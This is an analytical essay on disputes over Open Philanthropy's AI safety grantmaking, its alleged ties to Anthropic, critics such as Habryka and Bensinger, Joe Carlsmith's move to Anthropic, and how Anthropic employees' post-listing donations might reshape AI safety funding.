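On 14 November 2024 Muehlhauser tried to correct what he called misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy declined to fund most of what it saw, for many reasons, and he said most guesses he had heard about why it refused particular grants were wrong. His colleagues also advised more than 20 other philanthropists. Over the previous year they had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

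He thought the AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate, and that people criticised them too rarely. Several grantees regularly criticised them in official communications, and organisations that had received money through Open Philanthropy regularly supported policies that nearly all the frontier companies seemed to oppose. He also acknowledged that some organisations might prefer a funder without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies.

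Under questioning, he conceded part of Habryka's main charge. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the limits were fuzzy and far from Habryka's claim about anything "even slightly right of center". Good Ventures paid for plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place people in congressional offices of both parties. He didn't answer in the thread when asked which kinds of advocacy were off limits.

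Muehlhauser thought the limits barely mattered, because other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and the shortage was of good conservative projects. Habryka didn't believe this, and thought Open Philanthropy had little contact with the people who could do such work, partly because of its own earlier choices. He knew of one or two projects that had found funding with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and he sensed that it had been slightly unhelpful. A shortage of applicants could support either view, since people don't start organisations they expect nobody to fund.

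Dickens asked for examples of grantees criticising AI companies and of policies that the companies opposed. In January 2025 Muehlhauser posted a colleague's list of 32 links to criticism by staff and grantees. Habryka asked whether one of the critics, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect, was a grantee or employee. The colleague checked again and found that the list included two Future Perfect journalists by mistake, since Open Philanthropy had never funded the publication. Habryka had also wrongly assumed that ARC never took Open Philanthropy's money, when it had received some in 2022. Muehlhauser said he would fund ARC again if it had room for more funding.

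The links are good evidence that working for Open Philanthropy, or taking its grants, didn't silence people. But nearly all were individuals' posts on X, whereas Muehlhauser had originally been talking about official communications. One link was a critical essay about Anthropic's research on interpreting its models, and another was a safety scorecard, partly graded by grantees, that covered Anthropic and its rivals. Neither told Anthropic to stop, which was the kind of criticism Habryka considered risky.

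### The 2025 podcast

Habryka made his case at greater length in the spring 2025 podcast episode from Aceso Under Glass, where he focused on Good Ventures and Moskovitz's reputation. The hosts read out Open Philanthropy's written response at the end but still called the episode "pretty one sided", and Habryka wasn't happy about that either.

Habryka thought Open Philanthropy did more harm than good even apart from the constraints set by its donor, Good Ventures, although he was much less confident about that part. He said this to correct a listener on LessWrong who took him to mean that Open Philanthropy would make good grants if Good Ventures let it. He added that Open Philanthropy would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it, since he had been impressed by Karnofsky's judgement on many issues that the organisation had since got wrong.

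Another listener defended Moskovitz, largely by quoting the reasons he had given in 2024. One reader of the transcript called the episode a "self-indulgent whinge" and said it could explain why the funders had lost interest in Lightcone.

### Habryka's interests and his predictions

Habryka lost money when Good Ventures withdrew, and he now has a second interest in the argument because he is building an alternative. In *Good discourse needs leadership*, an interview with Wolf Tivy, he discussed a project to reform grantmaking that is meant to handle $35 million a quarter. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he and Austin Chen discussed it as a plan for a better platform for the S-process, the method SFF uses to divide money between applicants. Donors who stop trusting Coefficient Giving are natural customers for such a project. But his complaints predate the project, and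 he had been trying to bring in other funders for years.

He has said his predictions are usually too optimistic. A few months before SPARC, the summer programme, lost its funding, he put the chance of that at only 50%, and he didn't foresee the limits on conservative projects at all. Raemon, another LessWrong commenter, tended to agree that he had been "not paranoid enough" overall, but thought at least one of his predictions about Anthropic had been too pessimistic.

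Someone else recalled that Habryka had once given a 20–25% chance to a theory of coordinated bad behaviour that turned out to be false. The theory seems to have involved a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic around the time of Altman's firing. Habryka agreed that it was mostly wrong. Theories given a 20–25% chance should turn out false most of the time, so this one is weak evidence about his calibration.

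Habryka may have been overconfident about Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. He told Muehlhauser that it was about 95% and offered to bet on more than 90% for 2024. Open Philanthropy put other donors' share that year at about 15%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Habryka was leaving out money that donors would have given anyway.

On this record, Habryka is a fairly good witness on the donor's constraints, because he had sources inside Open Philanthropy and Muehlhauser later confirmed part of what he said. He is a weaker witness on Anthropic.

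### Which refusals each explanation predicts

The testimony contains three possible explanations for refused grants. Staff or Moskovitz may have been loyal to the companies, Moskovitz may have been protecting his reputation and following his own preferences, or staff may have judged the projects weak or had no time for them.

| Type of grant | Company loyalty predicts | Donor's reputation and preferences predict | Merit and staff time predict | Record |
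|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured critics of AI companies | Refusal | Support | Mixed results | Several grantees criticise the companies |
| Groups telling Anthropic to stop | Refusal | Probably refusal | Mixed results | Habryka thought it risky; he named no lost grant |
| Right-of-centre policy groups | No effect | Refusal | Mixed results | Good Ventures ruled out some kinds |
| Rationality programmes and insect welfare | No effect | Refusal | Mixed results | Good Ventures withdrew from both |
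| Blunt warnings to policymakers | Refusal | Refusal if the messenger might embarrass the donor | Refusal if the messenger lacks experience | One commenter reported blocking, which eased over time |
| Evaluations and voluntary company policies | Support | Support | Support if staff expect them to work | Strong support, according to the same commenter |

The policy commenter's case rests mainly on the last two rows, but they do little to separate the three explanations, because all of them can predict the same result. The refusals to fund conservative policy groups and insect welfare are more informative, because the donor's own preferences give a reason for them and loyalty to Anthropic doesn't. The measured critics are evidence against any strong version of company loyalty. A weaker version, in which grantees may criticise Anthropic but mustn't say it should shut down, remains possible.

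Merit and limited staff time probably explain many refusals that looked suspicious from outside. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of grantmakers had held that work back for a year or two, and that when his team looked for missed opportunities, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. After Open Philanthropy was renamed, Muehlhauser, again writing as lukeprog, gave further reasons why a good group might still be short of funds. The group might want other donors, have received a grant too recently for staff to look again, or be waiting in a queue.

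Outsiders can't easily check such explanations. An advocate who had built up a group to lobby Congress complained in 2025 that AI safety funders scored applications without written criteria, so a grantmaker's preference for familiar researchers could affect a decision without anyone noticing. The advocate thought grantmakers favoured research over advocacy because of their own research backgrounds. That bias would lead to much the same refusals as trust in the companies would.

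Karnofsky had the closest family tie to Anthropic, so if that tie drove the grants, they should have been worst while he was in charge. The critics instead remember them as best then. One commenter on the podcast had read about four years of grants and found that almost all those that might plausibly help with superintelligence dated from before Karnofsky left. The main testimony suggesting that company ties mattered is Habryka's recollection that Open Philanthropy used to be far more sensitive to criticism of the companies than it was by 2024.

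## Shared staff and shared views: the 2026 dispute

In April 2026 the argument shifted from grants to people. Someone on X asked what bad things effective altruists had done about AI risk, and Rob Bensinger, who had worked at MIRI for 13 years, answered. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with both rationalists and effective altruists, joined in response to his post, followed by Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, and Habryka. They argued mostly about whether Open Philanthropy and Anthropic had come to think alike.

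### Bensinger's charges and Alexander's reply

Bensinger began by saying that effective altruists had been a major early source of money and people for "two of the leading AI companies burning the commons". He later called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster. He thought the usual excuse, that someone else would have done the same, worked less well for effective altruists because their mix of traits and views was so unusual.

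He also accused the movement of spreading a habit of guarded speech. In his view, its members planned how to spin their statements instead of saying what they thought, and appealed to modesty to dismiss views they didn't like. He suspected that ordinary scientists in the same position would have been more open about their fears.

Alexander replied that this wasn't true. Apart from Bankman-Fried, he hadn't seen effective altruists lie much or hide their beliefs. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50% and had said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and had wished for five to ten more years. Neither man had said that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, but Alexander thought that was because they didn't believe it.

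Bensinger answered that a few frightening quotations proved little. He asked what someone who knew nothing about the danger would learn from Anthropic's average statement, weighted by how prominently the company made it. Amodei had given the 25% figure in answer to a question on stage, and the company's home page carried no warning. Amodei had spoken to lawmakers of the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", although he expected very powerful AI within years.

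Bensinger's test is the better one, because a company can be frank now and then and still reassure people most of the time. But nobody in the exchange tried to measure it. His examples were also nearly all about Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy's staff talked and even weaker evidence of how they chose grants.

Alexander also argued that a world without Anthropic would be worse. He pictured a race between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, none with a serious alignment team. The world might have gained a couple of years, but he thought they would have been pointless because people would have recognized the danger later too.

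That picture leaves out Google DeepMind, and it probably underrates the safety teams Anthropic's rivals would have had if Anthropic hadn't existed. In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone from METR listed 30 people at Anthropic with years of earlier technical safety experience, and expected to be wrong about roughly two of them. Twenty-one of the 30 had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and some would presumably have stayed there.

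Habryka thought the 200 or more people worried about AI risk who joined Anthropic, or who tried to gain influence inside OpenAI, could instead have drafted treaties, briefed members of Congress and explained the danger to the public. How good that alternative looks depends on how many of them would have done such work, which nobody knows.

### Does the funder think like Anthropic?

Bensinger had attributed three views to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". Shlegeris objected that this merged two groups who disagreed, and he went through the views one at a time. When he referred to Open Philanthropy's AI people, he meant Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and others who had worked there on the risk of misaligned AI around 2022. None of them still worked for the funder.

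| View that Bensinger described | Shlegeris on Anthropic's leaders | Shlegeris on Open Philanthropy's AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Worry only about risks that people can already see | A reasonable description | Wrong; they had spent years thinking about future risks |
| Assume that alignment is manageable and that governments can't coordinate, until someone proves otherwise | A somewhat reasonable accusation | Wrong |
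| Play down fears now to gain influence for later | Not very representative; they don't see themselves as coordinating with the safety community | Wrong; he had never felt such pressure from them |

Shlegeris talks to these researchers regularly, so he is well informed about them but also friendly with them. He wasn't defending Anthropic. He thought Amodei put the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, and called Amodei's doubts about an AI takeover "indefensible on the merits".

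Amodei could believe this and still give a 25% chance of disaster if he is mostly worried about disasters other than AI takeover. Alexander thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. If so, the 25% figure is weaker evidence of Amodei's openness about AI takeover than Alexander first suggested.

Both original writers then softened their positions. Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he meant to and for seeming to condemn all of the funder's past and present staff. He called his phrase about Amodei and the "cluster" confusing and sloppy. He also said he thought the movement's overall effect on AI risk was probably positive, though he was very unsure. He stood by much of his criticism of its culture but didn't know how to divide the blame between Open Philanthropy, Oxford's effective altruists, and MIRI and the rationalists.

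Alexander withdrew and apologised for his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He also accepted that Amodei didn't find an AI takeover very plausible. He still thought Amodei was a possible ally and better than he had expected the head of a leading AI company to be.

Alexander's reply upset Habryka so much that he wondered whether to keep working in the field. He agreed that Bensinger had caricatured people's views, but thought Shlegeris was defending the wrong people's views. Habryka took Bensinger's targets to be Anthropic's leaders and, to a lesser extent, the people now in charge of the movement's institutions, such as Berger. Someone replied that those people disagreed with one another too.

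Habryka was relying on memory when he said that Cotra had, some years earlier, said things that resembled the first and third views. He had no such complaint about her now. A commenter had ChatGPT search her writings, and it found no clear example. Habryka offered to look for quotations but was only about 75% confident that they existed in writing.

### Deference and "power-seeking"

Habryka argued that it made sense to group the funder, the movement and Anthropic together because they shared so many people. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive worked at Anthropic and was married to one of its founders, and by his count most of the movement's safety talent worked there too. He called employment "approximately the strongest common deference relationship we have". In his view, employees defer to their employer, and others in the movement defer to those employees.

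A commenter objected that people could overlap a lot socially and still hold very different views. A former head of MIRI worked at Open Philanthropy, for example, and few people would say that the two organisations agreed. The commenter thought Anthropic's leaders had very different views from most of the movement's safety people.

This is a fair reply to the claim that shared staff *prove* shared views. It is a weaker reply to the claim of deference, because people can privately disagree with a company and still hesitate to oppose it. But Habryka didn't identify a grant that deference had changed.

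He also saw critics' two accusations against the funder, Moskovitz's cuts and the closeness to Anthropic, as "highly related". He thought both came mostly from an attraction to what he called power-seeking, by which he meant gaining money, jobs and political access in the hope of doing good with them, without enough regard for the effect on honesty and trust. He said the habit wasn't unique to Open Philanthropy, and that some of the people best at resisting it worked there. But he had concluded that their views had surprisingly little effect on the organisation's priorities.

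Another commenter thought Habryka was conflating two separate things. Open Philanthropy's early researchers may have found MIRI's reasoning off-putting, while Moskovitz saw the rationalists as a risk to his reputation, and the two needn't have the same cause. The commenter also thought it would be odd to assume that the organisation's culture was the same after many senior people had left. Habryka replied that a successor's beliefs were a better guide to the surrounding community than a founder's.

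His main evidence was that he had predicted something like Moskovitz's cuts without knowing Moskovitz's particular beliefs, mostly by watching Anthropic's position in the community change. Such a successful prediction would be impressive, but his forecasts about SPARC and conservative policy work had been too optimistic.

The theory fits some of the record. Open Philanthropy openly gave OpenAI money in return for influence, and Moskovitz included political influence among the things he had to ration. It fits other parts badly, such as Moskovitz's wish to stop being responsible for the rationalists, which seems more like an attempt to withdraw than to gain power.

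If Habryka is right, the same outlook would have produced both the closeness to Anthropic and the cuts. Neither need have caused the other, so this wouldn't show that company ties shaped grants. Moskovitz could have sold his shares, and Karnofsky could have worked elsewhere, without changing which projects the funder thought would reduce its influence.

### Does most safety talent work at Anthropic?

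Habryka estimated that about 55% of "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism worked at Anthropic. A commenter doubted this, especially if the figure included non-technical people. Habryka replied that he had made spreadsheets over the years and checked the number with others. He got a figure well above 50% when he listed organisations' full-time safety employees, but he thought that method overcounted. He hasn't published the spreadsheets, so nobody else can check whom he included or how he weighted them.

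Anthropic's share depends heavily on how people are weighted. Suppose a movement has 200 safety people, 80 of them at Anthropic. By headcount, Anthropic has 40%. Counting each of those 80 people double raises its share to 57% (160 of 280), while counting each of the other 120 double lowers it to 25% (80 of 320). Someone using the same staff lists could therefore put Anthropic's share at "most" or "a quarter", depending on whose work they think is more valuable.

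Deciding who counts as a safety person is just as hard. In the separate discussion about METR, one participant named 14 of its staff who had long been part of the AI safety community. The person from METR had counted only two or three, because the others hadn't held full-time jobs in technical safety before joining.

That discussion supports the basic worry about concentration. Another participant thought Anthropic had massively harmed the supply of technical safety researchers elsewhere, while METR had done it little harm. The 55% figure is one man's guess, but Anthropic clearly employs a great many of these researchers.

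### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith explained his move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in unusual detail. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and eventually led the team that investigated its basic beliefs about AI. In November 2025 he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written principles it is supposed to follow. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, but wasn't sure.

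He went through the objections himself. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a safety-minded company could do useful things that outsiders couldn't, such as setting an example for the industry in testing for danger, but he was "less sure than I'd like to be". He also thought that working at a harmful company could be justified if one's own work there did enough good.

He called the concentration of safety talent at Anthropic a real concern, and said he was mostly "biting the bullet" on adding to it. To protect his freedom to speak, he had agreed with the company that he would need approval only to write about his work there. He could publish on other subjects in his own name, while keeping its communications staff informally up to date. He knew that social pressure could still restrain him, and said he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned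 to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his Anthropic shares lose value, but admitted that the financial incentive might still distort his judgement.

Carlsmith thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic was building would destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself would play an important part in that. He didn't believe any company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and said a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try. He didn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own now, but thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

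Carlsmith's piece is awkward for both sides. It is hard to read as guarded, even though he showed it to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing. But it also fits Bensinger's complaint that the movement supplies talent to companies its own members consider extremely dangerous. Carlsmith wrote it before he started the job, so it can't show whether working at Anthropic makes people more deferential.

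### When Anthropic's staff become the donors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could weaken the critics' accusation that the field depends on Moskovitz's preferences, because it could give the field hundreds of rich donors. But if most of those donors made their money at Anthropic, the listing could strengthen the accusation that the field depends on people with a stake in the company.

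The co-founders' 80% pledge dates from January, when Fortune (2026) reported it, and rising share prices have since made it much more valuable. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued it at about $79 billion at the latest private share price, compared with $112 billion at the listing price.

The money falls into three parts, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*:

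- The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic's stock market filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.
- About half of the staff take part in a programme for donating shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in roughly $53 billion more from the company.
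- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. It hasn't said when the fund will start paying out.

Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, much of the money could sit in donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let donors recommend grants but have no minimum yearly payout.

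Giving the shares away wouldn't necessarily reduce the founders' control of Anthropic. Under the arrangements Sataua describes, they jointly control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Each founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes by retaining just 2% of the main-class shares they held at the listing. A separate trust can appoint most of the board.

Some of this money could go to work that Good Ventures avoids. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the grants it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar on AI safety, because they include good projects that Good Ventures isn't well placed to fund. But new donors will need advice, and Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If most donors consult the same few advisers, the field could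 gain a lot of money but few independent opinions.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum feared that Anthropic money would go overwhelmingly to technical research and leave little for people who want to stop the companies. That is plausible, since donors tend to fund what they believe in, and people who believed Anthropic should stop would be less likely to work there. But Carlsmith's views show that some staff are far more worried than the company's public image suggests, and those staff might fund criticism of it once the grants start.

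The prospect of donations could affect what people say even before any money is given. In June 2026, commenters on *Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes* (2026) discussed whether criticising Anthropic might put its staff off giving. One critic replied, "I don't need their money, I'll say what I want", and thought too highly of some employees to believe they would hold honest criticism against anyone. Another commenter, David Mathers, noted that Amodei had promised to give long before he was rich, but said he would probably still bet against Amodei giving most of his wealth away.

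Organisations that need grants, such as Lightcone, can't be as relaxed about it as the first critic. Lightcone's 2025 fundraising appeal mentioned possible gifts from Anthropic employees.
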